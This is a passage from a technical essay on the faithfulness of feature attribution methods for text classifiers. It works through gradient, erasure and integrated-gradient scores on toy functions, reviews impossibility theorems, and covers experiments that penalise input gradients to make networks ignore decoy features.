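Plain gradients hardly helped the BERT student. They helped the LSTM student more, but random highlights alone raised its score from 71.1% to 75.8% (a gain that was not statistically significant), so the choice of words may account for only a point or two of the improvement. Integrated gradients did better, and attention was the most effective method overall. If helping a student were the same as being faithful, these results would contradict Jain and Wallace's conclusion about attention.

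A method could do well on this test by highlighting good sentiment words that the teacher had ignored. The teacher agrees with the true label in more than nine reviews out of ten, so highlights that help a student judge sentiment also help it imitate the teacher. The design does prevent leaks, and the code that marks the class by position gave the students no consistent advantage.

Pruthi and colleagues suggest that people might do better if they could query a model themselves. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) lets participants edit a text and watch the prediction and explanation change. Their task is to make the model less confident in its prediction. This comes closer to testing an attribution than asking for an opinion does, because a reader who believes a highlight can act on it and see whether the prediction changes. But participants can also learn about the model from the edits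 alone, so an experimenter has to compare them with others who could edit the texts but saw no highlights before crediting the highlights. And when an edit lowers the model's confidence, the evidence about the edited word comes from the change in the model's output, which an experimenter could have measured without a reader.

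## Mathematical analysis: what each score measures and where it fails

Applying the formulas to very small functions, where anyone can see how each word affects the output, is a stricter test than showing heat maps to readers. Gradient and erasure scores are exactly right on some of these functions but fail on others in ways that better software could not fix. Several theorems prove similar failures for whole families of methods.

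### The linear model

Suppose that a model computes a weighted sum, with a weight vector $w_t$ for each position $t$ and a constant $b$:

$$f = b + \sum_t w_t \cdot e_t$$

The gradient with respect to $e_t$ is $w_t$, so gradient×input equals $w_t \cdot e_t$. Replacing $e_t$ with the zero vector removes the same term from the sum, so the leave-one-out score is also $w_t \cdot e_t$. The terms do not interact, so zeroing any group of words lowers the output by exactly the sum of their scores. A text of 20 words has over a million such groups, and the effect of removing any group can be calculated from just 20 scores.

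Even here, some scores depend on where zero lies in the embedding space. Suppose we take the toy classifier that averages the embeddings of "a dull film", add 1 to the first number of every embedding in its vocabulary, and subtract 1 from the logit to compensate. The classifier still gives the same output for every possible text, but gradient×input increases by 1/3 for each word, from 0.1 to 0.43 for "a", from −0.5 to −0.17 for "dull" and from 0 to 0.33 for "film". Ranked by absolute value, which is how Jain and Wallace ranked their gradient scores, "dull" drops from first place to last. Zero-vector removal changes in the same way, while deletion and the gradient norm stay the same.

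*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses images of handwritten digits to show that some saliency scores depend on how the input is encoded. It compares two networks with identical outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Plain gradients produced the same heat map for both networks, but gradient×input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline produced different ones. Using a black image as the baseline fixed the problem for integrated gradients, because black is the same picture under either encoding, but word embeddings have no obvious equivalent of a black image.

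A correct score for a linear model can also mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. Suppose the number of praising words in a review reflects both the film's quality and the reviewer's general enthusiasm, while the number of exclamation marks reflects only enthusiasm. The best linear predictor of quality then gives exclamation marks a negative weight to correct for enthusiasm, even though they are unrelated to quality. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises gradients, integrated gradients and several other methods for giving suppressors non-zero scores. These scores are still faithful to the model, since it does use the exclamation marks.

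### Saturation

In the remaining examples each input $x_t$ is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, and removing a word changes its 1 to 0. Take a classifier whose logit is $4x_1 + 2x_2$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(4x_1 + 2x_2)$$

With both words present, the logit is 6 and the probability is 0.9975. The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, about 0.00247 at this point, and multiplying it by the weights 4 and 2 gives the gradient×input scores. For the leave-one-out scores, removing word 1 leaves a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.881, and removing word 2 leaves a logit of 4 and a probability of 0.982.

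| Score at (1, 1) | Word 1 | Word 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input, probability | 0.0099 | 0.0049 | 0.015 |
| Leave-one-out, probability | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, probability | 0.332 | 0.166 | 0.498 |
| All three methods, logit | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Removing both words lowers the probability to 0.5, a fall of 0.498. The gradient×input scores add up to only 3% of that fall, because the probability curve is almost flat at a logit of 6. The leave-one-out scores add up to about a quarter of it, because whichever word remains keeps the probability high. Word 1's score is twice word 2's under gradient×input, but about 7.5 times word 2's under leave-one-out. All three methods agree on the logit because the model is linear there, but most people want to know about the probability or the decision.

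Saturation at the output would have done little harm to Jain and Wallace's comparison, which used only ranks. Saturation inside the network is more serious, because it can affect one word and not another. Consider

$$f = \sigma(6x_1) + 0.2x_2$$

with both words present. Gradient×input gives 0.015 to word 1 and 0.2 to word 2. The leave-one-out scores are 0.498 and 0.2, so the two methods rank the words in opposite orders. Removing word 1 changes the output more than twice as much as removing word 2, yet the gradient at (1, 1) shows almost no trace of it. The gates of an LSTM are sigmoids, which gives such networks many places where this can happen.

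### Redundancy and conjunction

The classifier that needed only one of "dull" and "tedious" corresponds to the function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which is 1 if either word is present. Its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which is 0 when the other word is present. When both words are present, gradient×input and leave-one-out therefore give each word 0, though removing both words takes the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients do better because they average the derivative along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both inputs equal $\alpha$ at each point on this path, so the derivative is $1-\alpha$, which averages 0.5, and each word gets 0.5.

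The function $x_1x_2$ is a conjunction, which outputs 1 only if both words are present. A model might respond this way to "not" and "funny". Removing either word changes the output from 1 to 0, so each word has a leave-one-out score of 1, and its gradient×input score is also 1. Each score correctly gives the effect of removing that word alone, but the two scores sum to 2, twice the output. For a conjunction of five words, the sum would be five times the output.

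The table sets these two functions beside a plain average. All three output 1 when both words are present and 0 when neither is.

| Function | Output with one word removed | Gradient×input | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

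Integrated gradients give the same scores to all three functions, so those scores alone cannot show whether deleting a word would leave the output unchanged, halve it or reduce it to zero. Leave-one-out scores do show this, but they don't show the effect of deleting both words. Two numbers cannot specify both the separate effects and the joint effect, because the joint effect can differ from the sum of the separate effects by an amount called the interaction.

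One remedy is to score groups of words. The pair scores 1 for each function in the table, and this score together with the single-word scores reveals the interaction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) formalizes this argument by proving that ordinary attributions fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. Finding the groups is difficult because a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs and over a million possible subsets. Li and colleagues tried to find the important groups without testing every one by searching for the smallest decision-changing set.

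### Points that no word occupies

These examples used derivatives at inputs of 0 and 1, as though a word could also be half present. In real text it cannot, and the scores of gradient methods depend on what the function does at inputs that never occur. Compare $x_1x_2$ with

$$x_1^2x_2^3$$

The two functions are equal on all four possible inputs, so removing words cannot distinguish them, and their leave-one-out scores are identical. But gradient×input at (1, 1) gives 1 and 1 for the first function and 2 and 3 for the second. Integrated gradients give 0.5 each for the first and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second. Adding $\frac{c}{2\pi}\sin(2\pi x_1)$ to either function keeps its values at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$ the same but adds $c$ to its derivative with respect to $x_1$ at $x_1 = 1$, so the difference in gradient×input can be arbitrarily large.

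Embeddings have the same problem in more dimensions. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens occupies 30,000 isolated points in a space of perhaps 300 dimensions. Ordinary training provides no correct answers for the points in between. The gradient at "dull" describes movements to neighbouring points that no word occupies. To estimate the effect of replacing "dull" with "bright", one has to extend the slope over the whole distance between them:

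$$\nabla_{e_t} f \cdot (E_{\text{bright}} - E_{\text{dull}})$$

Gradient×input is the same kind of estimate, with the sign reversed, for a move to the zero vector. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the error in the estimate for a move of length $d$ is at most $\beta d^2/2$. For a deep network and two distant embeddings, this bound may exceed 1, the largest possible change in a probability, which would make it useless.

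Gradients in trained models may still be related to the effects of words. A network uses the same weights for every word, and its output probably varies fairly smoothly between many of them. Nguyen's readers guessed outputs about as well from gradient highlights as from word omission, which would be surprising if gradients were unrelated to those effects. But the definition of a gradient does not guarantee this relation, which depends on how training shaped the network.

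### The softmax argument

A classifier with several classes usually converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Adding the same quantity $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$, and $g$ can be any function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

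Suppose that the logits for "positive" and "negative" are $4x_1 + 2x_2$ and 0. Adding $5x_2 - 4x_1$ to both gives $7x_2$ and $5x_2 - 4x_1$. Their difference is still $4x_1 + 2x_2$, so the probabilities don't change. But gradient×input for the "positive" logit at (1, 1) changes from 4 and 2 to 0 and 7, which reverses the ranking. Erasure has the same problem when its effect is measured on a single logit, because the leave-one-out scores change in the same way.

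Log-probabilities escape the objection. Their gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

and since the probabilities add up to 1, adding $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient adds it once and subtracts it once. Probabilities themselves are safe too, as is the difference between two logits. A two-class model with one logit and a sigmoid, like the saturation example, has no spare function to add, because its logit is fixed by the probability as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

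*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. After an alteration that left the model's probabilities unchanged, heat maps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, whatever the class. Heat maps based on the probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could in principle produce models that behave alike near an input but have very different logit gradients.

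Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit gradients in normal image classifiers still look so orderly. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, which allows a logit to be read as the logarithm, up to a constant, of how common an input is within a class. On this reading, the logit gradient points towards more typical members of the class, so it reflects the data as well as how the model tells classes apart. To test this, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with extra loss terms that brought the distribution implied by the logits closer to the real images or pushed it further away.

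Srinivas and Fleuret then removed the pixels that the gradients ranked as least relevant and recorded the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell less when the gradients came from models with a better implied distribution. This held even for an ordinary classifier trained without the extra terms, which lost more accuracy when its own gradients were used to rank the pixels. If another network's gradients predict a classifier's behaviour better than its own do, the gradients may largely reflect the images that both networks learned from. They advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

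Gradients of log-probabilities have a milder version of the problem. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency wave $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss (the negative log-probability). The loss changes by at most $\epsilon$, but its gradient can change by $m\epsilon$ in each dimension. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, two models whose losses differ by at most 0.001 can have gradients that differ by 10. In text, the wave could even be zero at every embedding that occurs, like the sine function above.

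### Local approximations and "no free lunch"

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all do the same kind of thing. Each of them fits a simple linear model $g$ to the network $f$ around an input $x_0$, by minimising an average error over random changes $\xi$ to the input:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

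The scores are the weights of the fitted linear model. The methods differ in which input changes they consider and in whether the linear model must match the network's slope or its output.

| Method | Changes to the input | Quantity matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random shifts, shrinking towards zero | Slope |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies) | Random shifts of a fixed typical size | Slope |
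| Gradient×input | Scaling the whole input by a factor just below 1 | Slope |
| Integrated gradients | Scaling the whole input by factors from 0 to 1 | Slope |
| Leave-one-out | Zeroing one feature at a time | Output |
| LIME | Zeroing random groups of features | Output |

The remaining methods are C-LIME (a version of LIME that uses small random shifts) and a version of SHAP. SHAP scores a feature by the average effect of adding it to every possible subset of the others.

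Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure the effects of different changes to the input. Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem states that no linear approximation is accurate for all such changes. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over the input space. For any explanation that is accurate over one set of changes, there is another set over which its error is at least $d$. When the network is linear, $d$ is zero and the bound is trivial.

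The conjunction $x_1x_2$ is an example. Its output is 1 when both words are present and 0 for the other three inputs, and any linear rule is off by at least 0.25 on at least one of the four inputs. A linear rule with the leave-one-out scores as weights correctly predicts the output for the full text and both single removals, but it predicts −1 for the empty text, where the output is 0. With the weights from integrated gradients, the rule is correct for the full and empty texts but off by 0.5 for both single removals.

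Han and colleagues also found the pattern in a network that predicted countries' life expectancy from 20 health and economic features. Leave-one-out, LIME, gradient×input and integrated gradients were best at identifying unimportant features when the researchers tested explanations by setting features to zero. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were best when the researchers added random noise to the features instead. A method's rank in a perturbation test therefore depends partly on the choice of perturbation.

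The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Its proof finds one input where the explanation is badly wrong and builds a neighbourhood that contains it, but a user may not care about that input. Han and colleagues say that once someone has specified which changes matter, the best explanation is the one fitted to those changes. If a user wants to know what each single deletion would do, that explanation is the leave-one-out score.

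For text, they call gradient methods "invalid" when inputs can only be 0 or 1, and recommend erasure methods instead. When each position can hold any of thousands of words, they consider none of the eight methods suitable, because none tries other words. These judgments depend on their requirement that a method should recover the whole model whenever the model is simple enough to recover. A gradient that fails this requirement is still the correct slope at an embedding. But people who read heat maps of text want to know about words, and removing words matches that aim more closely than moving through the embedding space between them.

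Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach a similar view in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works. They argue that every such method depends on choices, including how to define a feature's absence and which baseline to use, and that researchers should report these choices with every heat map.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a more negative result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over some baseline inputs. A method is *linear* if its scores for a sum of models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, and their advocates present these as advantages.

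The theorem concerns using the scores to infer how the model behaves near an input, for instance whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. It assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour far away, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input. Under these assumptions, inferences from the scores of a complete and linear method may be no better than random guesses.

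A function of one feature, with input $x = 1$ and baseline $x = 0$, shows how this happens. One model rises steadily, $f(x) = 0.5x$, while another rises from 0 to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls to 0.5 at $x = 1$. Any complete method must give the feature a score of $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 0.5 for both models. Yet a small increase in $x$ from the input would raise the first model's output and, if the second model's descent continued, lower the second's. Because the score depends on the function's value at the baseline, changing that value can produce any score without changing the function's behaviour near the input.

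The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients can be used to answer questions about small enough changes. Their paper does not discuss leave-one-out scores, but the worked examples show that these are not complete either, since they summed to 0 for the redundant words and 2 for the conjunction. Gradient×input fails completeness on the same two functions. So the theorem does not generally apply to the measures that Jain and Wallace used. This is little reason to favor those measures, because completeness is also what allowed integrated gradients to show that the redundant words mattered.

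The exemption may be narrower in practice for gradient×input. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), on a smooth enough model any method with completeness, linearity and a sensitivity property equals gradient×input plus a remainder. If the remainder is small, gradient×input will give nearly the same scores as a method the theorem covers. In the redundancy example, gradient×input was 0 and the remainder made up the entire score of 0.5.

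Bilodeau and colleagues also show that enough direct evaluations of the model can answer a precisely stated question. They recommend defining the task and then querying the model repeatedly, which they find can outperform more elaborate attribution methods. Leave-one-out is a simple case of this approach, and someone who suspects that two words are redundant can run the model once more with both removed. Bilodeau and colleagues tested their ideas on tabular data and images, so it remains unclear how often the failures they describe would occur with text.

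### What an explanation lets a reader rule out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much a person learns from an explanation. The person starts with a class of functions that the model might be. Seeing the prediction for one input removes the functions that give a different prediction. Seeing the explanation removes those that would have a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the functions left over form a less complex class than before:

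$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

Here $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels on $n$ random points. An explanation that only restates the prediction is perfectly accurate, but it is uninformative by this definition because it rules out nothing new.

For linear functions, a gradient is as informative as possible, since the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. The gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof takes a function that fits the random labels and bends it in a tiny region around the input until its slope there matches the given gradient. This changes nothing at the sampled points, so functions with the given gradient can still fit the labels as well as the full class could.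 The gradient is uninformative even for functions that are linear apart from tiny wiggles, because the slope at a point may come from a wiggle.

Gradients become informative again if the functions' gradients are limited both in size and in how fast they change; a limit on size alone is not enough. A developer can also supply the missing information by certifying that the explanation varies only slowly within some distance of the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that without a guarantee of this kind, an outsider learns nothing tangible about a complex model from a gradient. They doubt that such explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

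They studied continuous data and did not analyse leave-one-out scores, but their definition seems to favour erasure when the inputs are texts. Anyone who knows the prediction and a signed leave-one-out score can work out the output for the shortened text. If that text has some chance of occurring, this rules out functions that could have fitted other labels there. The score gives only a little information, since it concerns one shortened text, but a gradient concerns a neighbourhood so small that it contains no other text at all.

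A developer who knows a network's weights has an advantage over the outsider in this theory, because the developer can sometimes bound that network's smoothness, or at least sample it by computing gradients at nearby points and at other words.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines how explanations rank features that carry the same information. Equally accurate models may rely on different ones, as when Li and colleagues' GloVe networks switched from one dimension to another after retraining. A ranking therefore cannot be both faithful to each model and stable across models, unless it leaves some features unranked against each other. The core proof takes four lines, and software has verified it. A change of ranking after retraining may therefore be accurate.

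### How far the claims hold

The mathematics establishes claim (a), that a score is the correct value of its own formula. It establishes claim (b), that scores predict the effects of changes to the input, only for changes where this follows from the formula itself. For gradients, those changes are vanishingly small movements of an embedding, and Ross and colleagues' description of gradients as "necessarily faithful" is acceptable only in that sense. For other changes, both methods need assumptions about the model. If the model is additive, the scores predict the effect of removing any group of words, and if its gradients change slowly, they predict the effect of moderate movements of an embedding.

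The mathematics does not establish claim (c), that the scores show which words the model relied on. When both words are present, the redundant model makes the same prediction as a model that ignores the text and always outputs 1, and gradient×input and leave-one-out give zeros throughout for both models. The prediction and scores alone therefore cannot distinguish the two models. One more run with both words removed would distinguish them, because only the redundant model would change its answer.

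Sometimes no number of runs can show which word a program used. For example, one program might search a text for "dull", answer "negative" if it finds it, and search for "tedious" only if it does not. Another might search for the same words in the opposite order. The two programs give the same answer to every text, so every removal has the same effect on both. But when a review contains both words, the first program uses only "dull" and the second uses only "tedious". To find out which word a program used, one would have to examine the steps it took to reach its answer.

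## Training experiments: penalising input gradients

Jain and Wallace cited *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) to support the face validity of gradients. Ross et al. trained networks to have small gradients on misleading inputs, then tested them on data where those inputs no longer helped. This is better evidence than a heat map because accuracy on new data doesn't depend on a reader's opinion.

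Ross and colleagues started from the problem that a model can be accurate for bad reasons. They describe a model for pneumonia patients that treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care, so fewer of them were readmitted. Ross and colleagues reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, forcing the explanations to match expert knowledge should also correct the behaviour.

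### The loss function

Ross and colleagues mark the inputs that a network should ignore in a table $A$, where $A_{nd} = 1$ if feature $d$ is irrelevant to example $n$ and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term rewards right answers. Here $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term rewards right reasons by penalising the squared gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all the classes with respect to each input feature that $A$ marks as irrelevant. The third term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small, which discourages abrupt changes in its output. The constants $\lambda_1$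 and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the second and third terms.

If $A$ contains only zeros, the second term disappears. If it contains only ones, training shrinks every gradient. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that this can improve performance on new data, so a gradient penalty can help a network without any information about which features are misleading.

The penalty uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, which differs from the gradient of a single probability. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of one class and $z$ its logit. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)\nabla z$, while the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is $(1-2p)\nabla z$. At $p = 0.99$ the first is about $0.01\nabla z$ and the second is $-0.98\nabla z$, so the penalty still acts on confident predictions, where saturation has flattened the probability. At $p = 0.5$ the penalty is zero, however steeply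 the logit changes with the input. Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities because they worked best in practice, but they often displayed gradients of the probability.

They shrank gradients on irrelevant inputs instead of enlarging them on relevant ones for two reasons. First, an accurate network may have small gradients even on relevant inputs when an example is far from the decision boundary, the point at which the network's answer changes. Second, nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant inputs should be, whereas zero is an obvious target for irrelevant ones. They preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features because the marks might be wrong, and to training on altered inputs because someone would have to decide how to alter them.

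Researchers usually set constants like $\lambda_1$ by measuring accuracy on held-out data. This fails if the held-out data contain the same misleading feature, since the network that exploits it will score best. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal. They used 1,000 in most experiments. With a much larger value, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

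When nobody knows which features are misleading, a method called find-another-explanation builds $A$ from the gradients themselves. It trains a network without the penalty and marks every input whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one, usually 2–5% of the total. It then trains a second network with a penalty on the marked inputs, marks the inputs where that network's gradients are largest, and repeats. The process stops when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change. An expert can then choose among several accurate networks that seem to use different rules.

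### Colour images with two valid rules

The first experiment used images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could classify every image correctly by learning either rule.

Without a penalty, the largest gradients fell on the corners every time Ross and colleagues retrained the network from new random weights. When they penalised gradients in the corners, the largest gradients moved to the top row. They needed to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to cause this switch, but 50 were enough if every training step included marked images. At intermediate penalties, the network had large gradients in both places.

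This evidence is partly circular, because Ross and colleagues inferred the network's rule from its gradients, which they had just penalised. Images that satisfied only one of the rules would provide an independent test. Their accuracy result is more persuasive. When they penalised gradients at every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. The penalty clearly directed the network towards useful pixels.

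### Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer

MNIST is a standard set of images of handwritten digits. To make Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's brightness was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so it identified the digit. In the test images, the brightness was random.

On ordinary MNIST, their network classified 98% of training images and 96% of test images correctly. With the grey decoy squares added, it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test set. Penalising the gradients on the squares brought test accuracy back to about 96%. The network now depended on the squares too little for random shades to noticeably reduce its accuracy.

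Iris-Cancer combines four measurements from iris flowers with 30 from breast tumours. Each of its 100 examples pairs a flower with a tumour so that either can predict the label. Over 350 random train-test splits, the network averaged 92% accuracy on the test examples, and 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the iris measurements from them. When training penalised the input gradients for the iris measurements, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test examples included those measurements.

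Find-another-explanation also worked on both datasets. On Decoy MNIST, one round of penalising the first network's largest gradients restored ordinary accuracy. On Iris-Cancer, later networks did worse in training but better on the test data without iris measurements. These results are stronger evidence for gradient explanations than the results with hand-made marks, because here the gradients had to locate the misleading inputs. If they had pointed elsewhere, the penalty would probably not have helped. However, the method was not entirely stable. By the last round on Decoy MNIST, some of the networks had begun to use the squares again.

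### The comparison with LIME

Ross and colleagues also compared gradients with LIME. On Decoy MNIST, both methods showed that the network had mistaken a 7 for a 3 because of the grey square, but LIME showed more clearly how much the digit itself mattered. On Iris-Cancer, gradients were large on the iris measurements, while the only important feature LIME found came from the tumour data. The fall from 92% to 81% shows that LIME had missed something the network depended on.

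Gradients were also much faster to compute. The table gives the time per explanation on a laptop, which Ross and colleagues meant only as a rough guide.

| Dataset | Input features | LIME | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris-Cancer | 34 | 0.03 s | 0.000019 s |
| Colour images | 75 | 1.03 s | 0.000013 s |
| Decoy MNIST | 784 | 1.54 s | 0.000045 s |
| Newsgroup posts | 5,000 | 2.59 s | 0.00052 s |

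LIME has to run the network on many altered copies of the input, whereas a gradient takes about as much computation as one prediction. This matters for training, which needs new explanations at every step. LIME also uses a fixed number of altered copies, so in a long document it may never remove some words, and its scores then vary from one run to the next.

### What a successful penalty shows about gradients

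Ross and colleagues argued that if gradients are faithful, penalising them should change a model's behaviour. The penalty did change behaviour, but this does not show that gradients are faithful, because the penalty could work even if many individual gradients were misleading. The penalty's effects accumulate over thousands of training examples, so it may be enough for the gradients to reveal a cue in some of them. By contrast, someone reading a heat map needs the gradients to be right for the particular text it shows.

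Decoy MNIST shows how the inference could fail. The squares in the training images have only ten shades, spaced 25 brightness levels apart. A network's output could change between these shades but stay flat around each one. Such a network would predict the digit from the shade, yet its gradient on the square would be zero for every training image, so the penalty would have no effect. The recovery in accuracy shows that training did not produce such a network. The definition of a gradient does not rule one out, so the penalty's success must have depended on how this network behaved between the ten shades. The network had only 50 and 30 units in its two hidden layers, and the third term of the loss kept its weights small, both of which make a function with flat steps harder to learn.

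Ross and colleagues call input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model". In the same passage they admit that gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary and so do not capture salience as well as some other methods. They also say that gradients are hard to interpret when single features mean nothing to users, as with pixels or the components of word2vec embeddings. Their claim is consistent with these limits only if "faithful" means that a gradient gives the correct slope at a point. Their other term for gradients, "first-order explanations", is more accurate.

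The remark about word2vec is a problem for Jain and Wallace, whose networks take word embeddings as input. Ross and colleagues' only text experiment did not use embeddings. They trained a small network to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one, with 94% accuracy. Its inputs were the TF-IDF values of 5,000 terms. A term's TF-IDF value is its frequency in the post, reduced if the term is common across posts. A small change to this value means slightly more or less of the term, and zero means the term is absent, whereas a small change to an embedding has no such meaning.

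They also did not penalise any annotated words in this experiment. They found that gradients and LIME gave similar weights to the same words, including some odd ones, such as "13" for Christianity and "edu" for atheism. When they applied find-another-explanation to the posts, the important words changed from round to round and mostly remained intuitive, but test accuracy was unstable. The experiment therefore gives little support to gradients over embeddings, and it does not show that a penalty removed a cue from a text model.

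### Networks with small gradients that still use the cue

The failure in the staircase example also occurs in practice. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, trained a small network to classify points in a plane while ignoring their height. With Ross and colleagues' penalty but no penalty on large weights, the decision boundary was vertical near each training point, so the gradient with respect to height was close to zero there. The boundary curved between the points, so moving a point up or down could still change its class. Adding a strong penalty on large weights straightened the boundary.

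Heo and colleagues also proved a version of this result for Gaussian processes, statistical models that assign probabilities to functions. They fixed the derivative with respect to an irrelevant feature at zero at every training point, then calculated a lower limit on how much the prediction would still change if that feature varied. This limit is small only if the functions are very smooth. In a neural network, developers can usually control smoothness only for all features together, so making the network ignore one feature may also make it less sensitive to the useful ones.

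Their alternative was to train on altered inputs. If $m$ marks the irrelevant features and $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, their method minimises

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_d| \le \kappa} \ell(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y)$$

where $\epsilon \odot m$ is a change of up to $\kappa$ in each marked feature, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. The network has to give the right answer even for the worst such change. This addresses changes of a definite size, as erasure does, instead of the slope at one point.

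The method works poorly when there are many irrelevant features, because the worst change becomes difficult to find. Heo and colleagues give an example with a linear model trained on random changes. Each of $D$ irrelevant features equals the correct answer exactly, while the one relevant feature equals it with noise. The relevant feature gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$, where $K$ increases as the noise decreases. With $K = 10$, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature and 0.1 for 90.

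They compared the methods on four image tasks. The first was a harder Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy filled half the picture, swapped sides at random and indicated a wrong digit in testing. The second was telling healthy plant leaves from diseased ones in images where the background revealed the answer. The third was detecting skin cancer in images where many harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them. The fourth was recognising objects in photographs with annotated irrelevant regions. The table gives percentage accuracy on the first three tasks. The "worst" columns give accuracy on the class or group of images on which each network did worst.

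| Training | Decoy digits, average | Decoy digits, worst | Leaves, worst | Skin, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Worst-case changes | 67.6 | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 96.9 | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The gradient penalty raised all four figures, but on the digits it left a large gap that disappeared when Heo and colleagues combined the two methods. On the skin images, the penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. On the photographs, Heo and colleagues compared the effects of adding noise to the relevant and irrelevant regions. By this measure, the penalty made the network depend less on the irrelevant regions, but accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3%. Combining the two methods reduced this dependence further and kept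 accuracy at 94.6%.

To understand the gap on the digits, Heo and colleagues measured the size of the gradients on the training images. In the network with the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023, about a quarter of that on the digit half. In a network trained on altered inputs, with a method that computes guaranteed limits on the output, the gradient on the decoy half was 6.7, only 5% of that on the digit half. The decoy gradients differed almost 3,000-fold, yet the networks had similar accuracies of 72.5% and 68.1%, so the absolute size of the gradient is a poor measure of how far each network depended on the decoy. The ratios don't predict the ranking either, because the network with the smaller ratio was slightly less accurate. Heo and colleagues think that the gradient penalty flattened the whole function, including its response to the digits.

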